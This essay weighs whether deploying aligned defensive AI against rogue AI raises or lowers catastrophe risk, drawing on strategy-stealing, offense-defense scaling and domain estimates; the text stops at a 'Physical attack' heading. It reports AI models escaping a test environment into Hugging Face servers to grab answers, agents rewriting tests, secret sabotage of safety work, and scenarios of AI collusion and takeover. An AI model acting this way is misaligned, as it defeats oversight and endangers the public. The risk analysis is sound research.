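# Does deploying aligned AI against rogue AI raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

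## What does it mean to set aligned AI against rogue AI?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems now work as agents that take a goal from a person, plan the steps, write and run code, and reach other computers over the internet, with little supervision. Some researchers fear that such a system could escape human control and do great harm. One proposal is to counter it with other AI systems that work at the same speed but do what people intend. The idea is natural, since people already use software to catch malicious software. But the defending systems would have to be powerful themselves, and the conflict would take place on machines that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on. Whether the proposal makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on the kind of defense and on the alternative it is compared with.

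### Basic terms

An *aligned AI* is a system that reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a propensity, and adds that the intentions may be those of developers, users or society as a whole. If a programmer asks an AI agent to make a failing program pass its tests, an aligned agent repairs the program, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests. Reliability is hard to establish because good behavior under familiar conditions proves little. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. The agent looked aligned until they moved the coin, when it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

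A *rogue AI* is an AI system that acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intend. In July 2026, for example, AI models that the company OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, uses a similar definition. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a narrower one, in which a "potentially rogue" AI is an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. The broader definition is more useful here because it includes cases like the Hugging Face break-in, and so leaves open how often a rogue system would cause a catastrophe.

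An AI agent that obeys a criminal is not rogue in this sense, since it does what its user wants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) likewise lists malicious use and rogue AIs as two of four separate sources of catastrophic risk. A defender often cannot tell at first which one it faces. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had driven the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), five days before OpenAI came forward. People defending against rogue AI will therefore spend some of their time, perhaps most of it, on AI that people have sent to attack.

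*Defensive AI* is aligned AI that people deploy to detect, block, remove or destroy rogue AI. For example, Hugging Face was already using language models to sort its security alerts, and the models flagged the July break-in.

A *catastrophe* is mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. Data theft or a day-long power cut would not count. An outcome can be a catastrophe even if the rogue AI is defeated, for example if people stop it by switching off the power grids of several countries and millions die for lack of water and medicine.

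The *offense-defense balance*, a term from the study of war and security, is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defense. When that amount is low, each extra unit of defense adds less safety.

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. The dilemma is worst when other states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

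### From fixing software to using force

The mildest form of defense is to find and repair software flaws before an intruder can exploit them. An AI system searches for the flaws, and people or other programs repair them. *The future is AI vs. AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, mentions a service of this kind from the security company Palo Alto Networks. Repairs also keep out human hackers, so the work is worthwhile even if no dangerous rogue AI ever appears.

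The next use of aligned AI is to watch for intrusions. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) gives the example of a power grid, where a model that has learned the grid's normal readings could flag strange voltages or code running silently at a substation before equipment is damaged. A system that only raises alarms can fail by missing an intruder or by wasting responders' time with false alarms.

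Removing an intruder from one's own systems takes more authority. After the July break-in, Hugging Face closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. An AI system with the power to do this could also lock out legitimate users or take down a working service by mistake. But the machines' owner gave the system that power and can take it back.

That stops being true once the defender pursues a rogue AI onto other people's systems. The clearest case is hunter/killer AI, Vermeer's name for software that would spread through computer networks to find a rogue AI and delete it. It would run on machines whose owners had never heard of it, and many of those machines would be abroad.

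The most forceful option is an armed attack on the things a rogue AI runs on, such as data centers and power stations. Vermeer examines an extreme version, in which the United States would explode nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land at high strength would take about 150 detonations. In plans like this, people give the orders, and defensive AI would identify the targets, recommend the strike or steer the weapons.

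A single phrase covers this whole range, so people can easily shift from one end to the other without noticing. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses to an escaped AI into three classes by cost. "Countermeasure AI" appears in the lowest-cost class, with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, but a footnote places the tools Vermeer proposes one class higher, with network shutdowns. Both placements make sense if the first means something like an alarm that can act on its owner's network and the second means software loose on the internet.

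The case for defensive AI can hold for some actions on the range and fail for others, partly for reasons of law and consent. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, suggest asking which human institution a defensive AI resembles. A private security company can protect its clients' premises but has few rights beyond them. Police can go further, but only within their own state and after someone breaks a law. An army or a secret service can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. The last possibility they list is an AI that has taken over the functions of the state itself, which raises the greatest worry about who controls the defender. Monitoring, fixing flaws and removing intruders all fit the role of a security company. Pursuing a rogue AI requires at least police powers and, across a border, powers closer to those of an army.

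Mistakes also get harder to undo. An owner can dismiss a false alarm or restore a wrongly deleted file from a backup, but nobody can recall a missile. Some defenses can also do harm even if no one ever uses them. A standing ability to break into foreign computers may alarm other governments as soon as they learn of it, while well-maintained software does not.

Harsher measures also have greater benefits, because repairs and alarms do little about a rogue AI that has already copied itself to thousands of poorly defended machines. But if flaws are scarce and owners notice intruders early, a rogue AI has fewer places to spread to, and fewer crises require pursuit or force.

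### Raise or lower, compared with what?

A claim that defensive AI lowers risk leaves out half of a comparison. At least three are in use, often without anyone saying which.

One way to judge aligned AI as a defense is to compare it with no defense at all. This comparison is somewhat useful for measuring the value of defense as a whole, but almost any defense that works looks good by it. Nobody faces this choice, because companies and governments already protect their computers.

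A more demanding comparison is with human security staff using ordinary tools such as virus scanners, backups and the off switch, so that only what AI adds counts. Part of what it adds is speed. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the July attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that this took hours, where the usual methods take days. But ordinary tools can also be fast without AI. Gruetzemacher points to the automatic systems that halt stock trading in a crash, disconnect parts of an electrical grid or shut down a nuclear reactor, and proposes similar circuit breakers for AI.

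Finally, using aligned AI against rogue AI can be compared with not building the dangerous systems in the first place. Vermeer finds that none of the available technical measures is likely to stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world, and so leans toward prevention. Otto and SammyDMartin argue that pausing AI development needs difficult global coordination, and that a strong enough defense might make the world less dependent on achieving it. Bengio adds a reason to doubt that restraint by careful developers would be enough, since knowing how to build safe AI does not stop someone else from building unsafe AI.

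The same defensive system can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 5% in a world with defensive AI.

| Compared with | Chance of catastrophe in that world | Effect of defensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 10% | 5 points lower |
| Human defenders with ordinary tools | 6% | 1 point lower |
| Not building the dangerous systems | 1% | 4 points higher |

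Two people might agree on every number in this table but disagree about whether defensive AI is a clear improvement or reckless, because they disagree about whether restraint is a real option. If it isn't, because some developers will go ahead regardless, the fair comparison is between defensive AI and human defenders.

### Adding up the risks

For any one of these comparisons, the change in the chance of a catastrophe is a sum of four additions minus one reduction:

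**Change in risk = D + H + E + B − P**

- **D** is the added chance that the defender itself becomes the danger, through misalignment, theft or misuse.
- **H** is the added chance that the fight harms people on a catastrophic scale, for instance by disabling the systems that supply food and water.
- **E** is the added chance that states escalate against each other because one of them takes the defense for a threat.
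- **B** is the added chance of catastrophe from further rogue systems that the build-up of defensive AI brings into being.
- **P** is the chance of the rogue-AI catastrophes that the defense prevents.

A negative total means the defense lowers the risk. All five terms must cover the same period and use the same comparison, and each possible catastrophe must count under only one term. For example, if a government mistakes a defensive program for a cyberattack and launches missiles, the deaths count under E, even though people also died in a fight.

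The build-up term is the easiest to overlook. Bengio describes how armed forces that want AI agents for cyberwar may give them more and more autonomy because autonomous agents perform better, and so unintentionally produce a rogue system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same pressure among rival states and companies, which can push each to deploy unsafe systems even though all would prefer not to. Defensive programs are equally exposed to this pressure.

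P is the chance that a rogue AI makes a serious attempt at something catastrophic, multiplied by how much the defense lowers that attempt's chance of success. Continuing with the invented figures, suppose there is a 12% chance of a serious attempt, and that it would succeed half the time against human defenders with ordinary tools. That gives the 6% in the table. If defensive AI lowers the success rate from 50% to 25%, it prevents 3 percentage points of risk. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 6% to 5% if the four additions total 2 points, but rises to 7% if they total 4, even though the defense has halved rogue AI's success rate.

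Much therefore depends on how likely a serious attempt is. Bengio and colleagues find that experts disagree widely, with some considering severe loss of control implausible and others considering human extinction a plausible outcome. If the chance of an attempt is 2% rather than 12%, the same defense lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. H would also shrink, because without a rogue AI only a false alarm could start a fight. But D, E and B don't depend on a rogue AI appearing. The people least worried about rogue AI therefore have the most reason to object to an ambitious defense against it, though they still have good reason to fix their software.

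### Why the question became practical in 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face came five months later, and OpenAI did not learn of it until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Bomey and Sabin report that by late September researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI security incidents, while the public had known of only dozens. That same week, the chipmaker Nvidia and more than 100 other companies announced an open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and, if necessary, quarantining them. Companies are thus already buying and installing the milder forms of defensive AI, while hunter/killer AI remains a proposal.

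## Why might aligned AI be expected to win, and why might it not?

The simplest reason to expect aligned AI to win is that there should be more of it. Companies and governments own most of the world's computers, money and laboratories, and they want AI that does what they intend. A rogue AI would start with whatever it could steal or earn. Several prominent people hold similar views, though they disagree about how the aligned side would stay ahead.

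### The optimistic case

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, is the most confident that aligned AI would win. He expects many groups to build advanced AI gradually and to learn along the way how to make it behave, though some will fail. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he describes the result as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI." His example is a hostile government whose AI tries to talk Americans into voting a certain way. He expects that the message would never reach them, because each person's own AI assistant would be at least as smart and would treat it as spam.

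This works only if nobody has a large secret lead. LeCun thinks nobody will, because ideas in AI spread fast. Other groups reproduced AlphaGo, which beat champion players of the board game Go, within three months and without detailed instructions. LeCun also expects slow progress, and told Brown University (2026) that within five years researchers might at best be on a good path to human-level AI. The argument could hold even if progress is faster, because it depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else. But fast progress can turn a three-month delay into a large gap in capability.

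Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rely less on aligned AI to police rogue AI and more on protective technology. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* introduced *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people relative to technologies that harm them.

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its darker ending, the leading AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030 and then triggers them. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this story while everyone else's defenses stand still. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters,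 lamps and virus sensors in buildings. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together these would reduce spread 18-fold, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles.

Buterin doesn't expect a clean victory, and thinks a full biological war with AI would still be extremely dangerous. He hopes instead that a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI from attacking, since an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose. For this to work, the leading AI must not control local police and other physical security, be able to hack every country's defenses at once, or dominate the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare.

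In *The best way to counter bad artificial intelligence is using good AI* (2024), Andrew Makridis, a former chief operating officer of the CIA, makes a narrower case of the same kind. He wants AI that can recognize engineered pathogens and predict how they will spread.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) treats defensive AI as a "Plan B" in case regulation fails. Independent nonprofit labs in many democracies would develop it together, mostly with public money. If one lab accidentally produced a rogue AI, it would face several aligned AIs that were at least as capable. The labs would share their methods with each other but not with the world, because people will probably build rogue AIs from published research, and secrecy would keep the defenders ahead. Bengio concedes that nobody knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe.

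LeCun and Buterin therefore want knowledge to spread so that no one gets far ahead, while Bengio wants to restrict it so that defenders get far ahead of attackers. Openness also gives attackers good tools, so it makes people safe only if defenders can stop attackers who have equally good tools.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), makes the best-known case that it would be enough for aligned AI to keep level with rogue AI. The name comes from an argument in game theory that the second player in tic-tac-toe cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it, since an extra mark never hurts a player.

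Christiano applies the idea to influence over the long-run future. Suppose rogue AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, then runs as follows:

1. Divide the 99% into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rogue AI.
2. Whatever strategy the rogue AI uses to gain influence, each group can use an equivalent strategy and gain as much.
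3. So if the rogue AI can expect a final share *r*, each of the 99 groups can expect at least *r*. A hundred shares of that size cannot add up to more than the whole, so *r* is at most 1%.

The aligned side keeps its 99%. The assumption is that every strategy has an equivalent that people can use. Aligned AI of equal ability would find the same strategy independently, so nobody has to watch the rogue AI and imitate it. People only have to gather *flexible influence*, meaning things like money, computers and knowledge that are useful for almost any goal. They don't have to know yet what they want from the future.

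Even if every step holds, the conclusion only limits the rogue AI's share of the world. It doesn't rule out catastrophe, because a rogue AI could start a war that kills half of humanity and still leaves the survivors in control of 99% of what remains.

The 1% is also an average. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI's power grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If an AI's growth rate rises with its power, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. And if a sudden leap is possible, such as an algorithm that multiplies computing power a hundredfold, the first to find it might take everything. An expected share of 1% could then mean a 1% chance that the rogue AI makes the leap first and people lose the whole future.

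### Does the majority start out aligned?

The argument assumes that aligned systems start out holding nearly everything, but *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) points out that in AI 2027's darker ending they hold almost nothing. The leading company wrongly believes it has solved alignment, and nobody else learns how to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. Buterin's second-strongest AI may exist, but it isn't on humanity's side. In the discussion that followed, Abram Demski added that even hundreds of competing companies might not help, since they would all train their AI with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden expected that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would join forces against humanity and divide the gains.

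Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could defeat humanity if they worked together.

This objection defeats the argument. If the most powerful systems are misaligned, they have 99% of the resources and can copy whatever the aligned minority tries. Building more AI of the same kind wouldn't help, because the new systems would be misaligned too.

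An aligned rival could instead be somewhat behind the rogue AI. Kokotajlo fears that six months behind would be too far. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the most advanced systems, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson replied that six months seems fine, because an AI takeover and the physical infrastructure to resist it would both take years to roll out. Which of them is right probably depends on the method of attack. A slower rival would have time to catch up if the rogue AI needed an army of robots, but not if it needed only a virus or stolen passwords.

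People who own resources may also not use them for defense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. If the owners of 99% of the world's computers use most of them for other things, only the much smaller share they devote to defense counts. This weakness is serious but not fatal, because owners who survive a first attack can then devote more computers to defense.

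### What can a defender not copy?

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that alignment may be hard. People might get an AI to design better computer chips but be unable to get it to pursue long-term influence on their behalf. A rogue AI could then use its full abilities to gain influence, and people couldn't do the same with their AI. Human values could also drift as each generation of AI builds the next. Institutions that people create may also fail to do what people want.

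Aligned AI also has to protect people, whose bodies and minds are vulnerable. A rogue AI that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people need for food, but threatening it with a plague in return would be useless. Christiano notes that the imbalance could run the other way, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. He also suggests that some humans could go into cold storage and be revived later, though few people would call that a successful defense. A rogue AI might also corrupt people's judgment through persuasion, and some values may be easier to argue for than others.

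Other exceptions concern how the two sides behave in a conflict. The rogue AI may be more reckless, have a better bargaining position, or act as a unit more easily. People also want things other than influence over the distant future, such as a comfortable life now, and resources used for comfort can't be used to compete. In a talk about a world that has already solved alignment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that good values might lose out to "locust-like" ones that seek only growth and power. Christiano's remaining exception, about simulated worlds, is more speculative and has little to do with defensive AI.

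Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022). In a passage quoted by the commenter Max Ra, Byrnes lists advantages that out-of-control AIs have over good ones, including that they can steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, all without needing agreement among humans who want different things. A defender that respects the law has to buy its computers, get permission before entering someone else's machine, and wait for officials to decide, so a weaker attacker could win by acting first.

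A rogue AI gains an advantage from theft, lies and quick decisions, but a large enough lead in computing power can make up for it. If law and caution made each of the defender's computers only a tenth as effective, a lead of 99 to 1 would still be worth about 10 to 1. Obeying the law has benefits too, because an aligned AI's owners can use banks, courts and police openly, while a rogue AI has to hide, and the more it does the more likely someone is to notice. People can also agree in advance on what a defender may do in an emergency, so that it spends less time waiting for approval.

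Wars and pandemics are harder to defend against. They are bad ways to gain flexible influence but very effective ways to cause a catastrophe, which may be all some attackers want. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how this could happen even if every AI obeys its owner. Someone tells an AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, perhaps underground, and keep improving until it finds an attack that works. That AI isn't strictly rogue, but it poses the same problem for the defender. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that better network security would not help much, because the AI could work away from everyone else's networks.

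A larger lead helps the defender search for a rogue AI, but doubling the defender's computers doesn't make people twice as hard to kill. Nor can people count on a stalemate. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, observes that bargains between people or countries work only when neither side is fairly certain it could defeat the other. With a superintelligence, such a balance is far from certain. The defender could therefore win the contest and still fail to prevent a catastrophic attack. More resources help only to the extent that people use them to make themselves harder to hurt.

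### Does a defender need the attacker's abilities?

Some researchers think that protecting people takes an AI as dangerous as the one it guards against. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that to defend indefinitely against misaligned AI, without itself ruining humanity's prospects, a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against. It may need more of some and less of others, but it can't lack any of them. If so, people cannot use weak AI to defend against strong AI.

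The argument rests partly on human examples. Police who fight terrorists need to be able to shoot, as terrorists do. People who write malicious software can become good security staff if their motives change, and security staff could write malicious software if they wanted to, because both need the same understanding of the system and have to search it for weaknesses. The defender's search is harder since, as Otto and SammyDMartin note, the attacker needs to find only one weakness.

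But the post, though by its own account not well argued, also gives a good counterexample. An attacker has to show that a weakness exists, while a defender has to show that none do, and can sometimes do so by ruling out a whole category at once, without finding any weakness. In *formal verification*, programmers prove mathematically that a program cannot misbehave in certain ways, which takes quite different skills from hacking. Similarly, Buterin's air filters can remove viruses from the air without anyone needing to know how to design a virus.

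The thesis is therefore more convincing for pursuit than for protection. A defender probably needs comparable abilities to hunt down a hidden AI that is trying to outwit it, but may not need them to protect a building's air or a power station's software. In Buterin's terms, defenders should put more effort into armoring the sheep and less into hunting the wolves. He argues this partly because hunting every wolf requires a central power that watches everyone, and a capable rogue AI could take over that machinery and use it to attack.

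Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it is possible, but doubts that it always is. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. Demski objects that Buterin answers the attacks people have thought of (biological weapons, hacking and persuasion), while a superintelligence would probably think of a better one. General protections narrow its options, but nobody can test them against an attack nobody has imagined. This is a reason not to rely on armor alone against an AI that is far ahead. The objection is weaker if the rogue AI is only slightly ahead, since the defenders' own AI could look for the same attacks.

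### Strengthening defenses before the most dangerous systems exist

If building defenses takes less ability than hunting down a rogue AI, people can start building them before anyone has a superintelligence. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) centers a strategy on this idea. AI could help prove large amounts of code secure, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to escape or break into other computers. It could also watch for rogue activity, block attempts to manipulate people, and speed up the development of tests and vaccines. Even ordinary commerce would help a little, because aligned AIs competing for business would leave a rogue AI fewer easy ways to make money.

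Carlsmith considers research on alignment itself the most important use of AI for safety. That research would address the worst problem with the strategy-stealing argument, since the majority of AIs can't protect anyone unless they really are aligned.

The plan also depends on a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI helps build better AI, which speeds up the next improvement. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already trust to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI to improve it further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to give people the means to slow the capabilities loop down. If only capabilities research benefits from AI labor, he expects that developers will quite soon reach systems they can't control, unless they show a great deal of restraint.

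The best time for this work is what Carlsmith calls the *sweet spot*, when AI is capable enough to radically improve the world's defenses but not yet able to disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. If developers can manage only a limited pause, pausing then achieves more than pausing earlier, because much better AI is available to help. But Carlsmith also warns that developers who race toward dangerous capabilities and promise to stop at the last moment invite suspicion, and that earlier restraint might be good practice for later restraint.

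People may also fail to get good safety work out of the AI, either because they can't tell good work from bad or because a power-seeking AI secretly does it badly. Davidson suggested to Kokotajlo that a company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects, have human experts draw up their own list, and be suspicious if the AI had left out a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle the question. The AI could run many impressive projects but omit the few that would stop a takeover, and the staff would then argue about whether the omissions meant anything.

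Whether a sweet spot exists depends largely on how far the symmetry thesis is true. If a defender needs everything the attacker has, then any AI able to protect the world is also able to take it over, and there is no safe period to prepare. If verified software, clean air and fast vaccines can provide much of the protection, then the AI that helps to build them can be much weaker than the AI they protect against. Carlsmith leaves the question open, and adds that the sweet spot may come at different levels of ability for different kinds of safety work. The sweet spot could also exist but be too short to use. A few months might be enough to repair software, but would not be enough to install new ventilation in the world's buildings.

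## Does AI on both sides favor the attacker or the defender?

Better AI helps both those who protect computers, cities and public health and those who attack them. When both sides improve equally, attacks generally become either easier or harder, depending on how capable the two sides already are and what the attacker is trying to break.

### How the advantage moves as both sides invest more

Some definitions of the offense-defense balance treat it as a fixed ratio. If $3 million of attack is just enough to overcome $1 million of defense, then $6 million should be just enough to overcome $2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) questioned this with simple models of a ground invasion and a search for software flaws. In each model, when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. Garfinkel and Dafoe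 call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

The invasion model shows why. A defender has to guard ten points along a border without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker can mass its troops where it chooses. At most one unit fits at any point, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it destroys. When each side has one unit in total, the defender has only a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. When each side has three units, 1.2 get through. But with four units each, only 0.8 get through, and with five each, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and no point is weakly defended anymore.

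Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France in 1940 may not have reached this point. Its fortified Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its attack to take advantage of the gap. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have defended itself notably better.

Software follows the same pattern in their model. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. When both search thoroughly, the defender finds nearly all the same flaws, so the attacker has few zero-days left. In a system with ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days if each side finds one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten.

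In their analysis, the defender regains the advantage if it can cover every point of attack and if fully covering a point stops an attack there. Much of the disagreement about AI and defense is about whether people can ever reach that level of coverage.

### An example with a hundred flaws

A single usable flaw may be all an intruder needs, so defenders can get very close to full coverage and still be in trouble. The following example is invented, but it shows how close they have to get. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds each one with chance *p*, and the defender has fixed each one beforehand with chance *q*. A flaw is usable if the attacker finds it and the defender hasn't fixed it, which has a chance of *p*(1 − *q*). The attacker gets in if at least one of the *N* flaws is usable:

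**Chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *q*))^*N***

With 100 flaws and two equally good sides, so that *p* = *q*, the results are:

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

A defender who fixes 99 of 100 flaws is therefore no safer than when both sides could find hardly any. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If both sides found 77% of the 100 flaws, the attacker would find about 18 that the defender had missed. AI has improved since then, but this helps the defender only if AI finds nearly every flaw.

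When both sides find nearly all the flaws, the defender's thoroughness matters more than the attacker's skill. If the attacker finds 50% of the flaws instead of 99%, while the defender still fixes 99%, the chance of a breach falls from 63% to 39%. If the attacker still finds 99% but the defender fixes 99.9%, the chance falls to about 9%. So if the aligned side has more computers than a rogue AI, it should probably use much of that advantage to find the last few flaws, which may also be the hardest to find.

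Fixes also have to be installed. Suppose both sides find 99.9% of the flaws, but each fix reaches only 95% of machines. A typical machine then lacks about five of the hundred fixes, and the chance that the attacker can break into it goes back up to about 99.5%. It may be more realistic to suppose that the same 5% of machines miss every fix because their owners never update anything. The other 95% would then keep their 10% risk, but a rogue AI that needed somewhere to run could take over almost any of the neglected machines.

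The example assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws. If AI tools often find the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe think they might, the defender benefits. In the extreme case, a defender who runs the attacker's tool first leaves nothing for the attacker to find. This is a good reason to give defenders new models early. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes how Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it shared Claude Mythos Preview with a coalition of internet companies. New code makes the defender's job harder, because the defender must find flaws faster than programmers and their AI tools add them.

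### Estimates for different kinds of attack

A rogue AI could attack more than software. In July 2025, Otto and SammyDMartin published estimates of the balance between attack and defense in several domains for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. The estimates are personal judgments, which they call speculative.

| Domain | Balance today, in their judgment | What they are unsure about |
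|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors offense | Whether people can detect new pathogens as fast as attackers can make them |
| Software | Moderately favors offense | Whether proofs of security can cover large programs, and how fast owners adopt defenses |
| Persuading the public | Unclear, perhaps favors offense | Whether truth prevails |
| Persuading one person | Unclear, depends on the context | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
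| Physical attack | Depends on the context | How fast defenders can respond and buy equipment, and whether AI invents new weapons |
| Control of economic resources | Uncertain | How much economic activity a takeover would need |

Their ratings are only as good as the reasons for them, which differ a lot from one domain to another.

### Software

Software comes closest to meeting Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions. A flaw is useless to the attacker once the owner fixes it, and a company can send the same fix to millions of machines at little cost. AI has also made flaws much easier to find. The April 2026 release of Firefox contained 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview helped find, more than 20 times the monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand*.

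Repair hasn't sped up as much. Someone still has to check each report, decide how urgent it is, and write, test and ship a fix. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) identifies this work as the new bottleneck, especially for open-source software. Anyone can read open-source code, and small groups often maintain it. AI can send these maintainers reports faster than people can, including many poor ones, but it doesn't automatically bring them more staff or money.

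*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) simulates what happens in a company whose computers depend on each other when flaws are found faster than they are repaired. When the queue of repairs grows too long, the staff get worse at choosing what to fix first. Meanwhile, attackers need less and less time to turn a known flaw into an attack. The simulations compare automated repair, segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest), and both together. The results suggest that finding flaws faster is not enough on its own to protect the company.

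Delays in fixing a flaw also become more harmful the longer they last. In the model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), each attacker working on an unfixed flaw attracts others, so the number of attackers can grow until the fix arrives. Security can get worse even if attack and defense improve in the same proportion. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a simpler model to compare AI on both sides with AI on the attacking side only. When only the attackers have AI, the rate of successful attacks rises disproportionately.

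All of these models depend on how quickly defenders adopt AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believes AI can make computers safer overall if defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers. Some defenders will be slower, such as poorly funded organizations with old systems, which can't easily install AI defenses against attackers who have AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant in practice only if companies invest in defense. A country can also lose its AI defenses if they rely on a foreign model and the supplier cuts off access.

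In software, AI on both sides probably favors defenders in the long run, at least where owners install fixes promptly. Until then, the danger is greater because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders need time to repair it.

### Biology

Biology looks worse for defenders because they can't protect everyone quickly. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Making a cure may also be harder than making a poison. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable model might not easily find cures for toxins that someone developed with a weaker one, so a lead in AI would not guarantee safety.

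*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 RAND study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, suggests that biology already favors offense and that AI may increase that advantage. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also sees an asymmetry between attack and defense, but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

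Unlike hackers, biological attackers have to obtain materials and equipment and carry out difficult laboratory work. Experts disagree about how much AI helps with that. A rogue AI would also need robots, or people it had hired or deceived, to do the physical work. Each of these steps gives defenders a chance to intervene, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA. But *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) warns that current filters aren't good enough to catch dangerous synthetic proteins. It recommends a system that could design, test, manufacture and distribute treatments at machine speed, with factories in many places and drug approvals arranged in advance.

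Treatments for particular diseases require the defender to guess which disease an attacker will use. Measures that work against many diseases at once, such as Buterin's air filters or a broad-spectrum antiviral drug, would avoid this problem. They are therefore the most plausible way to get close to full coverage, although they would do little against poisoned food. Until they are widespread, biology seems to favor the attacker.

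### Physical attack

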